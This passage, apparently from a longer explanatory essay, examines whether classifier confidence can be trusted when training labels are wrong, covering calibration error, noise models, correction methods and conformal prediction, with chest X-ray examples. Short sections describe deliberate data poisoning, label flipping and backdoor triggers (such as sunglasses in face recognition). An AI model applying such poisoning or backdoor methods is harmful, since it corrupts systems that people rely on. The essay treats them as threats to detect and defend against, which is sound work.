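# Can a classifier's confident outputs be trusted when its training labels were corrupted?

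## Confidence, calibration and the ways labels go wrong

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might classify an email as "spam" or "not spam", or a chest X-ray as "fluid around the lung" or "no fluid". Developers collect examples, label each one with its class, and adjust the model until its answers fit the labels. Most classifiers also return a confidence, which is the probability the model gives to the class it chooses.

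Suppose that a hospital's classifier examines a chest scan and returns "no fluid, 97%". *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) describes how medical systems send low-confidence images to a physician for review, so a physician may never check an answer given at 97%. But the labels used to train chest radiography classifiers usually include some errors. Truhn, Geiger and colleagues (2026) point out in *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset* that the large public collections take their labels mainly from software that reads radiologists' written reports, and that this software has trouble with ambiguous words, hurried grammar and the many ways radiologists express doubt. "Small effusion not excluded" has to be labelled either "fluid" or "no fluid", and sometimes the software chooses the wrong one. If the classifier learned from labels like these, how far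 can the hospital trust the 97%?

Whether anyone is justified in relying on a classifier's confident output depends partly on what "justified" means. Justification may depend on the model's track record, as in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), where the chance that a belief taken from a model is true equals the model's accuracy over the relevant situations. It may also depend on what an inspector can see inside the model, or on how people specified, coded and maintained it. *Beyond transparency* (2025) contrasts these last two views.

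### Where the number comes from

A neural network, the kind of model behind most current classifiers of images and text, ends its computation with one real number for each class, called a logit. A higher logit means a stronger score for that class. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

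If the scan gets a logit of 4.0 for "no fluid" and 0.5 for "fluid", the exponentials are about 54.6 and 1.65, and the first makes up 97% of their sum. Softmax ensures that the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, but only training can make them match how often the predictions are correct.

Training minimises a loss, a measure of how badly the model's probabilities fit the labels. The usual loss sums, over all examples, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded class. An example adds about 0.03 to the loss if that probability is 0.97, and about 3.5 if it is 0.03. This loss is attractive because, in expectation, it is lowest exactly when the model's probabilities equal the true class probabilities for every input, a standard result cited in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017).

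The recorded class of an example, its observed label, can differ from the correct class, its clean label. The loss uses only observed labels. If a scan shows no fluid but the file says "fluid", a network that gives 97% to the correct answer has a loss of 3.5 on that scan, more than a hundred times what it would be if the file were right. Further training can reduce this loss by lowering confidence on all similar scans, or by fitting this one label individually, which is called memorisation. These two changes have very different effects on what a later 97% means.

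### Accuracy, calibration and the expected calibration error

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency: of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, 80 should be right. Guo and colleagues write the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Weather forecasts work the same way. Of the days with a 70% forecast of rain, about 70% should be wet, and a single dry day among them refutes nothing.

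A model can be well calibrated without being very accurate, or the reverse. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "cat, 70%" for each of ten pictures, of which seven show cats, two show dogs and one shows a toad. The model is perfectly calibrated because it is right 70% of the time, but it cannot tell a cat from a toad. A scan classifier that is right 95% of the time but always reports 99.9% confidence is accurate but overconfident.

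The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts $n$ test predictions into $M$ groups of similar confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, with more weight on larger groups:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in group $m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ the share of them that are right and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence. Take 100 invented scans in three groups:

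| Predictions | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.97 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.035 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.020 |

The last column adds up to 0.055, so the ECE is 5.5%. Overall accuracy is 83%. The model is overconfident in its highest-confidence predictions and underconfident in its lowest-confidence ones.

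ECE depends on how predictions are grouped, so figures based on different groupings are not directly comparable. With all 100 predictions in a single group, average confidence is 84.5% and accuracy is 83%, so the ECE drops to 1.5%. This happens because underconfidence in the lower-confidence predictions cancels more than half of the overconfidence in the higher-confidence ones. Evaluators often use ten or fifteen bins of equal width, but a well-trained network puts most of its predictions into the highest few and leaves the rest nearly empty. Penso therefore prefers an adaptive version with the same number of predictions in each bin.

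### From slips to backdoors

Wrong labels differ in how much pattern they have, and the pattern turns out to matter at least as much as the number of errors. Label noise covers the errors that arise without intent to mislead the model. (The idea of a clean label is itself a simplification. Pavlovic notes that annotators sometimes disagree for good reasons, and then no single class is plainly the correct one.)

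Slips have the least pattern. A technician who registers X-rays all day will now and then pick the wrong line in a menu of body parts, and which wrong line it is has little to do with the picture. *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* describes such entry errors as frequent, since the image files depend on details that people type in. The idealised form of a slip is symmetric noise, in which every wrong class is equally likely. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, define it for a clean label $y$, an observed label $\tilde{y}$ and a noise rate $\delta$:

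$$P(\tilde{y} = j \mid y = i) = \begin{cases} 1 - \delta & \text{if } j = i \\ \delta/(K-1) & \text{if } j \neq i \end{cases}$$

Some authors draw the replacement label from all $K$ classes, including the correct one. A 20% noise rate with ten classes then corrupts only 18% of the labels, so quoted rates can overstate the share of labels that are wrong.

Human confusion usually leans in some direction. People who label animal photographs for a website mistake a dog for a cat far more often than for a fish, an example from the survey by Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*. If the probabilities of error depend only on the correct class, the noise is class-conditional, and a noise transition matrix describes it completely. Each row of the matrix belongs to a correct class and gives the probability of each possible record. With invented numbers:

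| Correct class | Recorded as dog | Recorded as cat | Recorded as fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Cat | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Fish | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

In symmetric noise, the diagonal entries of the transition matrix are all equal, and so are the off-diagonal entries. Pair noise is the opposite extreme, sending every error in a class to one partner class. With ten classes and 40% of labels wrong, symmetric noise sends about 4% of a class's records to each wrong class, whereas pair noise sends all 40% to the partner class.

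Researchers generally treat pair noise as the harder case, but they explain it differently. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, observe that the corrupted examples are consistent with each other, while *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) stresses that the wrong labels are visually plausible. Both properties usually change together when an experimenter switches from symmetric to pair noise, so comparing the two noise types does not separate their effects.

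A transition matrix still assigns the same error probabilities to every example in a class, but labellers make more mistakes on some examples than on others. In input-dependent noise, the probability of error varies with the example as well as its class, $P(\tilde{y} \mid x, y)$ for an input $x$, so each example in effect has its own row of probabilities. Islam and colleagues describe a photograph of a dog that loses contrast until only a silhouette remains, which could pass for a black cat. Labellers would rarely mislabel a sharp photograph of the same dog. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives medical image diagnosis as the standard case. Faint signs of disease on a poor scan are easy to miss, so errors concentrate in the cases where a second opinion would be most useful.

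Sometimes the error covers a whole subgroup. For example, an intensive-care ward might write its reports on its own template, and the labelling software might read every "fluid" on that template as "no fluid". Bedside scans look different from others because the patient is lying down and the machine is portable. A model can therefore learn that bedside scans show no fluid, because no training label contradicts this. This is formally input-dependent noise, with an error probability of 1 for the ward's fluid cases and 0 elsewhere, although "noise" is a misleading word for errors that aren't random.

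All of this can happen by accident, but people can also corrupt training data deliberately to change what a model learns. This is called data poisoning, and its simplest form is label flipping, the insertion of examples with wrong labels. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that spammers tried to skew Gmail's filter by marking huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. A flipped label can look the same as an accidental error, but an attacker can choose the examples where a wrong label best serves their purpose. Attackers can also poison data without changing any labels, which is called clean-label poisoning. The American standards agency NIST (2025) describes attacks on malware classifiers in which attackers submit specially made files and leave the labelling to antivirus software.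 Checking the labels alone would not expose such attacks.

The most patterned corruption is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input has a chosen feature, called the trigger. In the basic attack, an attacker adds the trigger to a small subset of the training images and changes their labels to a target class. The classifier learns to link the trigger to that class because every training image with the trigger has that label. The trigger may be a small patch of pixels or a physical object. NIST mentions face recognition systems that researchers poisoned using sunglasses and earrings as triggers. An office door camera with such a backdoor would work normally for months, then identify a stranger wearing the right sunglasses as the manager and let them in. Researchers describe a backdoor using two measures. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on correctly labelled test inputs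 without the trigger, and attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the planted behaviour appears.

### Three test situations

Accuracy and ECE both count an answer as right when it matches the label in the test set. Pavlovic points out that the common calibration measures all assume access to correct labels. How much a good test score shows therefore depends on the test labels, and there are three situations to distinguish.

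In the most favourable case, the training labels contain errors but the test labels are clean. Khan and Misri create this case deliberately by corrupting the training file and leaving the test labels unchanged. It also occurs in practice, though it takes extra labelling work. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes CheXpert, a collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays. Software extracted its training labels from reports, but eight board-certified radiologists independently labelled its official test set. Clean test labels make it possible to measure a drop in accuracy or a gap between confidence and accuracy, at least for inputs like those in the test set.

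More often a developer labels all the data in the same way and then splits it at random into training and test sets, so the test labels share the training errors. Random errors in the test labels make a good model look worse, because they mark right answers as wrong and no model can predict them. Systematic errors make a bad model look better, because it can learn a flawed pattern and then pass validation against the same flaw, as *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) describes. *TamilEOT* (2026), which presents a dataset for detecting when a telephone speaker has finished, treats the accuracy of the test labels as an upper limit on meaningful scores, because a model that scored much higher would be agreeing with the labellers' mistakes.

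In the third situation, the test labels are correct but the test inputs never include the corrupted cases. To compare it with the other two, we can use the hundred invented scans and assume that every answer in the top group has a confidence of exactly 97%. We also assume that the five wrong answers in that group are for bedside scans from the intensive-care ward, where the model answers "no fluid" but there is fluid.

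| Test set | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ward included | 83% | 5.5% |
| Labels with the training errors, ward included | 88% | 3.5% |
| Clean labels, ward left out | 87% | 3.5% |

The model is the same in every row. When the test labels include the ward's errors, all 50 answers in the top group count as right, and the model even looks slightly underconfident there. Leaving the ward out of the test has nearly the same effect, although every label in that test is correct.

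Backdoors fall into this last situation almost by definition, since an ordinary test set contains no triggers. NIST similarly distinguishes poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance, which usually shows up in standard performance measures, from targeted and backdoor poisoning, which affect a small set of inputs. An evaluator could in principle add the missing inputs to the test. To include a neglected ward, the evaluator needs a list of the hospital's wards, but testing for a backdoor requires the trigger, which outside the laboratory may be known only to the attacker.

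## What mathematics says about confidence learned from wrong labels

A classifier with unlimited training data and enough capacity to fit any pattern in it learns the probabilities of the observed labels rather than of the correct classes, because the training loss uses only the observed labels. An output of "no fluid, 97%" then means that 97% of scans like this one would be labeled "no fluid". The share of those scans that really show no fluid depends on how the labels were corrupted.

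### The mixing relation

Let $T_{kj}$ be the entry of the noise transition matrix for correct class $k$ and recorded class $j$. An input $x$ can end up with the label $j$ by several routes, one for each class $k$ that might be correct. The route through $k$ has probability $p(y=k \mid x)$, the chance that $k$ is correct, times $T_{kj}$, the chance that the labelling process turns $k$ into $j$. Adding up the routes gives

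$$p(\tilde{y} = j \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} T_{kj}\; p(y = k \mid x).$$

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) uses this relation for class-conditional noise. The same sum holds for input-dependent noise, but each input has its own matrix $T(x)$.

Take a sharp photograph of a dog in a dataset with ten classes and 20% symmetric noise. The clean probability of "dog" is 1, so only one term of the sum survives, and the learned probabilities are simply the dog row of the matrix: 0.80 for "dog" and about 0.02 for each of the nine other classes. The classifier answers "dog" with 80% confidence and is right every time, which makes it underconfident. If the photograph is ambiguous and a class has clean probability $p$, the relation becomes, with $\eta$ for the noise rate,

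$$\frac{\eta}{K-1} + \Bigl(1 - \frac{\eta K}{K-1}\Bigr)\,p.$$

This rises with $p$ as long as $\eta$ is below $(K-1)/K$, which is 90% for ten classes. The most probable class therefore stays the same, and only the confidence shrinks. Patrini and colleagues point out that a high-capacity model can in principle withstand almost any amount of symmetric noise if it has enough data. But even mild symmetric noise can make simple models, such as linear ones, do little better than guessing.

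In the same example, the highest probability a network can correctly learn from the noisy labels is 0.80, even for the clearest photograph, so a network that outputs 0.97 after such training has not learned the probabilities of the observed labels. Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021), in *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization*, trained a small network on artificial data with three classes and got probabilities more extreme than any the noise allowed. The overconfidence was much worse than with clean labels. The ideal classifier is thus underconfident under symmetric noise, but a real one may be underconfident or overconfident, as the experiments in the next section show.

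Asymmetric noise can change the answer itself. Suppose that there are two classes, that an input belongs to them with clean probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and that labellers record 20% of the first class as the second but never make the opposite mistake. The learned probabilities are

$$0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.4 = 0.52.$$

The classifier now predicts the second class with 52% confidence, and on inputs like this one it is right only 40% of the time. The prediction reverses in the same way for every input whose clean probability for the first class lies between 0.5 and 0.625, because $0.8 \times 0.625 = 0.5$. Inputs with a higher clean probability are still assigned to the first class, and one at 0.95 gets 0.76. The reversed predictions all have confidence between 50% and 60%, so a hospital that sends low-confidence scans to a physician would catch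 them.

It would not catch the errors from the intensive-care ward whose "fluid" reports all became "no fluid". For scans from that ward, both rows of $T(x)$ give the label "no fluid" probability 1, whatever the correct class. Because the ideal classifier fits these labels perfectly, it also gives "no fluid" a probability of 1, even on a scan where the fluid is obvious.

### Undoing the mixture

Someone who knows the matrix can calculate the clean probabilities from the noisy ones, unless two of its rows are identical, as in the ward example. In the two-class example, dividing 0.48 by 0.8 gives the clean probability of 0.6. For more classes, they would multiply by an inverse matrix instead of dividing.

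Patrini and colleagues build the correction into training in two ways. The "forward" version multiplies the model's probabilities by the matrix before comparing them with the observed labels, so the model fits best when its output before the multiplication equals the clean probabilities. The "backward" version leaves the output unchanged and reweights the losses with the inverse matrix, so that the loss, averaged over the noise, equals the loss with clean labels. The forward version did better in their experiments on image and text datasets. The main weakness was the estimate of the matrix.

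Small errors in that estimate can change which class appears most probable. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) gives an example with five classes in which the true matrix yields a clean probability of 0.30 for the fourth class and 0.25 for the third. After a slight change to two entries of the matrix, the third class leads with 0.28 to the fourth's 0.26. The two classes have similar probabilities in this example, which is when a correction is most likely to change the answer.

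Even an exact noise matrix describes only averages. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) emphasises that a dataset contains a single draw of the noise, and nobody knows which draw it was. The paper shows that some mistakes on individual cases are therefore unavoidable, even for methods that correct the noise properly at the population level. For example, a classifier may misread a patient's scan because it resembles three that happened to be mislabelled.

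### Noise or real ambiguity?

Where would the matrix come from? The observed labels alone cannot supply it. Suppose that, among scans of a certain kind, 80% carry the label "fluid" and 20% "no fluid", and that no kind of scan in the dataset shows a more lopsided split. At least three accounts fit equally well:

| Clean probabilities | Share of labels flipped at random | Observed split | How often "fluid" is right |
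|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 20% | 80 / 20 | 100% |
| 90 / 10 | 12.5% | 80 / 20 | 90% |
| 80 / 20 | 0% | 80 / 20 | 80% |

In the first row the scans are clear and the labellers careless. In the last row the labellers are perfect, but the picture doesn't settle whether there is fluid. A classifier that has learned the observed split reports 80% in each case, and more scans with labels of the same kind would only measure the 80/20 split more precisely. Zhang and colleagues show that the problem is general. Whenever two matrices multiply to give the true noise matrix, one can assign the first to the world, as real ambiguity, and the second to the labellers, as noise, and the observed labels come out the same. There can be infinitely many such divisions. (This is a limit on what the labels reveal. What an inspector can find in a finished model is a separate matter, with limits of its own.)

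Breaking the tie requires outside information. Patrini and colleagues assume that each class has "perfect examples", inputs that belong to it with certainty, which later papers call anchor points. For a perfect example of class $i$, the mixing relation has a single term, as it did for the sharp photograph of the dog, so the probabilities that a well-fitted model gives to this input are row $i$ of the matrix. One perfect example per class is therefore enough to recover the whole matrix without any clean labels. If the perfect examples are unknown, methods look for them in the noisy data, which works only if the data contains them.

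Assuming that some examples are perfectly clear seems harmless for dogs and cats, since nobody doubts that some photographs show a dog. The assumption could be false for faint disease on X-rays. If even the clearest scans have only a 90% chance of showing disease, and labellers flip 12.5% of labels, then 80% of those scans will be labelled as diseased. An analyst who assumes they all show disease will attribute the other 20% to labelling errors and correct the classifier's confidence from 80% to 100%. The true figure is 90%, so the correction turns an underconfident classifier into an overconfident one.

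Clean data is the more direct remedy. If experts relabel a random sample of the dataset, comparing the old and new labels gives the matrix row by row. Several labels per example can also help. If two labellers each flip 20% of clear cases independently, they disagree on 32% of them ($2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2$). If both always record the truth about an ambiguous scan, perhaps because they know how the patient's case turned out, they never disagree. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) uses several annotators in this way to estimate unknown noise rates. It assumes that the annotators' errors are independent given the correct class, and also makes an assumption about which label corresponds to which class. Two radiologists misled by the same shadow violate the independence assumption, and their agreement on the wrong label is then mistaken for the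 truth.

### What random errors cost in data

If the noise is random and symmetric, the right answer survives, but finding it takes more data. The classical theory treats two classes whose labels flip at random with probability $\eta$, below one half. A rule with true error rate $R$ disagrees with an observed label in two situations: the rule is wrong and the label is right, or the rule is right and the label is wrong. The disagreement rate is therefore

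$$(1-\eta)R + \eta(1-R) = \eta + (1-2\eta)R.$$

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, calls this result, due to Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, central to the subject. It means that the better of two rules also disagrees less with the noisy labels, on average, but the gap between them shrinks as more labels are flipped. If one rule has a true error of 5% and another has 15%, they disagree with 14% and 22% of the labels when 10% are flipped. When 40% are flipped, they disagree with 41% and 43%, which reduces the original ten-point gap to two points.

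Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so telling apart a gap that is $(1-2\eta)$ times as wide takes $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many examples. The full theorem covers a learner who picks, from $N$ candidate rules, the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. With probability at least $1-\beta$ the chosen rule has a true error below $\varepsilon$ if the number of examples is at least

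$$m = \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2 (1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\beta}.$$

For a million candidate rules, a target error of 5% and a 5% risk of failure, this comes to:

| Labels flipped | Factor $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 14,000 |
| 10% | 1.56 | 21,900 |
| 40% | 25 | 350,000 |
| 49% | 2,500 | 35 million |

So 10% random errors modestly increases the number of examples needed, while 40% increases it greatly but still allows learning. At 50% the factor is infinite, because the labels carry no information. The absolute numbers are upper bounds, and Diochnos cites sharper ones, but the factor is not an artefact of the proof. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower bound with the same factor, even for learners that receive their examples as quantum states.

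The theorem assumes that the learner knows an upper bound on the noise rate $\eta$, which goes into the formula, and that the true rule is among the candidates. The second assumption makes the first unnecessary. If the true rule is among the candidates, the best candidate disagrees with the labels exactly as often as they are wrong, so the learner can estimate $\eta$ from its disagreement rate. Angluin and Laird's procedure tries upper bounds of 25%, 37.5%, 43.75% and so on until one is safely above that rate. Assuming that the true rule is among the candidates is another form of the perfect-example assumption, since it treats all remaining disagreement as noise rather than ambiguity.

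How much worse an adversary is than chance depends on what the adversary controls. In one of the models that Diochnos treats, chance decides which examples an adversary may touch, and the adversary then decides whether to flip each label. Choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements needs no more examples here than under random flips, since the adversary's only alternative to flipping is to leave a correct label in place. If the adversary may replace the input as well as the label, a learner can tolerate much less corruption. To guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ for every distribution of inputs, it needs the corrupted share to be below $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is about 4.8% for a target error of 5% and about 1% for a target of 1%. A learner that can tolerate 40% random flips, given more examples, may therefore fail when an adversary chooses 5% of the examples.

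### Measuring calibration with noisy labels

The expected calibration error compares confidence with accuracy, and wrong test labels affect only the accuracy. Penso uses this to repair the measurement. With symmetric noise, a prediction can match the observed label because both are right, or because both are wrong in the same way. If $A$ is the true accuracy in a group of predictions, the measured accuracy is about

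$$\tilde{A} = (1-\eta)A + \frac{\eta}{K-1}(1-A), \qquad\text{so}\qquad A = \frac{\tilde{A} - \eta/(K-1)}{1-\eta-\eta/(K-1)}.$$

With ten classes and 20% noise, a measured accuracy of 75% corresponds to a true accuracy of $(0.75 - 0.022)/(0.80 - 0.022)$, or about 94%. A classifier that reports 94% confidence on these predictions looks 19 points overconfident but is well calibrated. The calculation needs only the average accuracy in each group of predictions, so the evaluator doesn't need to know which labels are wrong. Penso extends it to an arbitrary noise matrix, again by multiplying by the matrix's inverse.

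Correcting the measured accuracy from 75% to 94% assumes that, within each true class, the model's errors are independent of the label errors. Without this assumption, 75% agreement with labels that are 20% wrong allows a true accuracy anywhere from 55%, if the model reproduces every wrong label, to 95%, if it gives the correct class wherever the label is wrong. The corrected figure is therefore close to the best case. True accuracy is nearer 55% for a model that learned from labels with the same systematic errors, or that fails on the same blurred images as the annotators did. The measured accuracy provides a partial check. If the assumptions hold, it cannot exceed 80% except by sampling error, so a measured 85% suggests that the model shares the labellers' mistakes or that the noise rate is overstated.

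Noisy labels do more harm when a developer uses them to adjust the confidence. The common method, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one number, chosen so that confidence fits the labels of a held-out set. Penso tested it on ChestX-ray14, a public chest X-ray dataset, after corrupting 20% of the held-out labels at random. One network, with an accuracy of 66%, had an adaptive calibration error of 4.6% before any adjustment. Ordinary temperature scaling raised the error to 11.8%. Scaling with the accuracy corrected for label noise, instead of the measured accuracy, lowered it to 1.5%, about as low as with clean labels. The mixing formula explains why ordinary scaling raised the error. It puts this network's measured accuracy about 13 points below its true accuracy, and the scaling lowered the confidence towards the measured figure.

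Penso's test used exactly the kind of noise that the correction assumes. When the noise rate is unknown, it has to be estimated, and the problem of the 80/20 split returns. Hanada and Futami estimate the rate from multiple annotators, and in partly synthetic tests their corrected calibration error stayed close to the one from clean labels. *LWCal* (2026), which finds several other standard recalibration methods unreliable under noisy labels, instead gives less weight to held-out examples whose labels contradict the model's score. This is sensible if the model is mostly right, but if the model has learned the ward's error, the method gives less weight to correct "fluid" labels on ward scans.

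### Sets of answers instead of one

Conformal prediction returns a set of classes that is guaranteed to contain the right class with a stated probability, say 90%, rather than a single answer with a trustworthy confidence attached. The usual method starts with a trained classifier and a separate calibration set of labelled examples. Each example gets a score, such as 1 minus the probability the classifier gives to its label, so a high score means a poor fit. For a 90% guarantee with 99 calibration examples, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If this is 0.85, the set for a new scan includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15.

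This guarantee holds because, if the new scan comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its score for the correct class is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among them, and so has a 90% chance of falling within the lowest 90. This is true however good or bad the classifier is, so wrong training labels don't break the guarantee, provided the calibration labels are right. A bad classifier produces larger sets.

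However, the guarantee holds only on average over all inputs. If the ward's fluid cases make up 3% of scans, the sets can omit "fluid" for all of them and still contain the right class 90% of the time overall. The symmetry argument also does not apply to an input with a backdoor trigger, because that input does not come from the same source as calibration examples without one.

Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration labels are correct. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) argue that wrong labels usually make the prediction sets too cautious. A wrong label is typically a class to which the classifier gives little probability, so it has a high score. A few such scores raise the threshold, and the sets grow. In their main example, they calibrated an image classifier with the labels of a single annotator, who disagreed with the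 majority of about 50 annotators on roughly 5% of the images. The sets were meant to contain the majority's label 90% of the time and did so about 93% of the time.

The proofs by Einbinder and colleagues cover random flips and classifiers that rank the classes in the right order. The user doesn't need to estimate the noise rate, but does need to know that the noise is of this harmless kind. In a simulation with ten classes and 5% noise, random flips raised coverage to about 94%, but coverage fell below the target when the errors turned the rarest class into the most common one. This could happen because the classifier, trained on labels with the same errors, gives the common class a high probability even when it is wrong, so the wrong labels have low scores and pull the threshold down. Einbinder and colleagues say that such noise is not uncommon in medicine, where annotators are likely to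 record rare abnormal findings as normal. This is hard to reconcile with their broader advice that users should feel safe ignoring label noise. They also prove that for any label noise, some scoring function lowers coverage.

A user who knows an upper bound on the share of wrong labels can get a limited guarantee about the correct class. If the observed label differs from the correct class in at most 5% of cases, prediction sets that contain the observed label 95% of the time must contain the correct class at least 90% of the time. This holds for any pattern of errors. But with 20% wrong labels, guaranteeing 90% this way would require sets that contain the observed label 110% of the time, which is impossible.

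Sesia, Wang and Tong (2024), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, work out in which direction wrong labels shift the coverage of prediction sets. They set a separate threshold for each class, take the share of inputs truly in the class whose score is below the threshold, and subtract the same share for inputs labelled as that class. Up to a small sampling term, the difference is how far the true coverage exceeds the promised coverage, so the sets are too cautious when it is positive and too bold when it is negative.

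As an invented example of the bold case, suppose that 20% of the scans labelled "fluid" show a drainage tube but no longer any fluid, and that the classifier has learned to go by the tube. At some threshold, the prediction sets include "fluid" for 99% of these scans but for only 88% of the scans that do show fluid. The share among all scans labelled "fluid" is $0.8 \times 0.88 + 0.2 \times 0.99$, or about 90%, so calibration to a 90% target looks perfect even though the sets include "fluid" for only 88% of the patients who have it. Under class-conditional noise, this cannot happen if true members of each class tend to fit that class better than members of any other class do. Sesia and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to check this condition in practice. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) restates a weaker version for a single overall threshold, where the difference only has to be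 non-negative at the threshold in use, but checking that still requires the scores of the correct labels.

Their remedy is to estimate the difference and adjust the threshold for it. The resulting sets meet the guarantee for every class, however poor the classifier, but the user must know the probability of each correct class given each recorded class. Alternatively, the user can use a reliable range for each entry in the inverse of the matrix of these probabilities, if the range comes from data outside the calibration set.

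Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, simplify the correction for symmetric noise. Their noise rate $\eta$ is the share of labels that a random draw replaces, where the draw may return the correct class. The sets then contain the observed label with probability

$$F_{\text{observed}} = (1-\eta)\,F_{\text{clean}} + \eta\,F_{\text{random}},$$

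where $F_{\text{random}}$ is the average set size divided by the number of classes. With 100 classes, a rate of 20%, sets of five classes on average and an observed coverage of 75%, the clean coverage is $(0.75 - 0.2 \times 0.05)/0.8$, or 92.5%. A user who took the 75% at face value would enlarge the sets for no reason, which gets costly when there are many classes to add. The guarantee includes a safety margin for sampling error. At this noise rate and a 5% risk of failure, the margin is 7 points with 1,000 calibration examples and 2.2 points with 10,000, whatever the number of classes. Here too the noise rate must be known. It really is known in one setting, when an organisation randomises labels itself to protect people's privacy. In medical imaging somebody has to estimate it.

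### A bounded number of poisoned examples

An attacker does not follow a transition matrix, so a defence must assume some other limit on what the attacker can do. In *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, Scholten and Günnemann (2024) assume the attacker can insert, delete or relabel up to a stated number of training examples and a stated number of calibration examples, choosing them with full knowledge of the method. Altering an input counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

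The defence uses a fixed rule, such as one based on the sum of an image's pixel values, to assign each training example to one of, say, 100 parts. A separate classifier trains on each part, and the score of a class depends on how many classifiers vote for it. Since each inserted, deleted or relabelled example affects only one part, four poisoned examples can corrupt at most four of the 100 votes. The defence divides the calibration set in the same way. Each calibration part produces its own prediction set, and a class enters the final set only if enough of these sets contain it. One can then calculate, for an individual input, whether the worst permitted attack could remove a class from its final set or add one.

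Scholten and Günnemann tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, with a promised coverage of 90%. When the attacker could change four examples, all in the calibration data, more than 93% of the prediction sets were guaranteed not to lose a class. The test used 22 parts, for which their voting rule requires a class to appear in at least 18 of the sets. Even a class that appears in all 22 can be lost if five sets are corrupted, so with this division the guarantee against lost classes covers at most four corrupted sets.

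Poisoned training data is harder to withstand. With 100 training parts and four poisoned training examples, the guarantee covered just over 34% of the prediction sets, which contained 3.2 classes on average. With three poisoned examples in each of the two datasets, it covered 31%. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so four is less than one in ten thousand, while a 5% error rate would be 2,500 images. These figures are worst-case guarantees, so an actual attack may well do less damage. Using more parts would tolerate more poisoned examples, but each classifier would train on fewer examples and be less accurate. This loss of accuracy already limits the method on larger image collections.

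The user has to supply the maximum number of poisoned examples, because the method does not estimate it. For an individual input, the method guarantees only that the attacker's examples did not remove a class from the set that the unpoisoned data would have produced, not that the set contains the correct class. If the hospital's own labels already recorded the ward's fluid as "no fluid" before the attack, the method protects that wrong answer too.

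## Experiments with random and human labelling errors

In theory, symmetric label noise makes an ideal classifier underconfident, but real networks can be either underconfident or overconfident. Researchers test this by corrupting a known share of the training labels, training the network as usual, and evaluating it on clean labels. The result depends largely on how many of the wrong labels the network memorises.

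### General patterns first, single labels later

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues showed that deep networks can fit labels assigned entirely at random. Random labels have no pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorising each one. In the same year Devansh Arpit and colleagues found that networks often learn structure shared by many examples before they memorise individual ones. *Confidence Adaptive Regularization for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) describes how this affects mislabelled training images. The network predicts their correct class early in training and later switches to the wrong label.

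The training loss explains why a network switches from learning the general pattern to memorising wrong labels. With ten classes and 20% symmetric noise, learning the general pattern raises the network's probability for the correct class towards the 0.80 ceiling on all images, including the mislabelled ones. At that point, a correctly labelled image adds about 0.22 to the loss and a mislabelled one about 3.8, so the mislabelled fifth of the data accounts for about four fifths of the loss.

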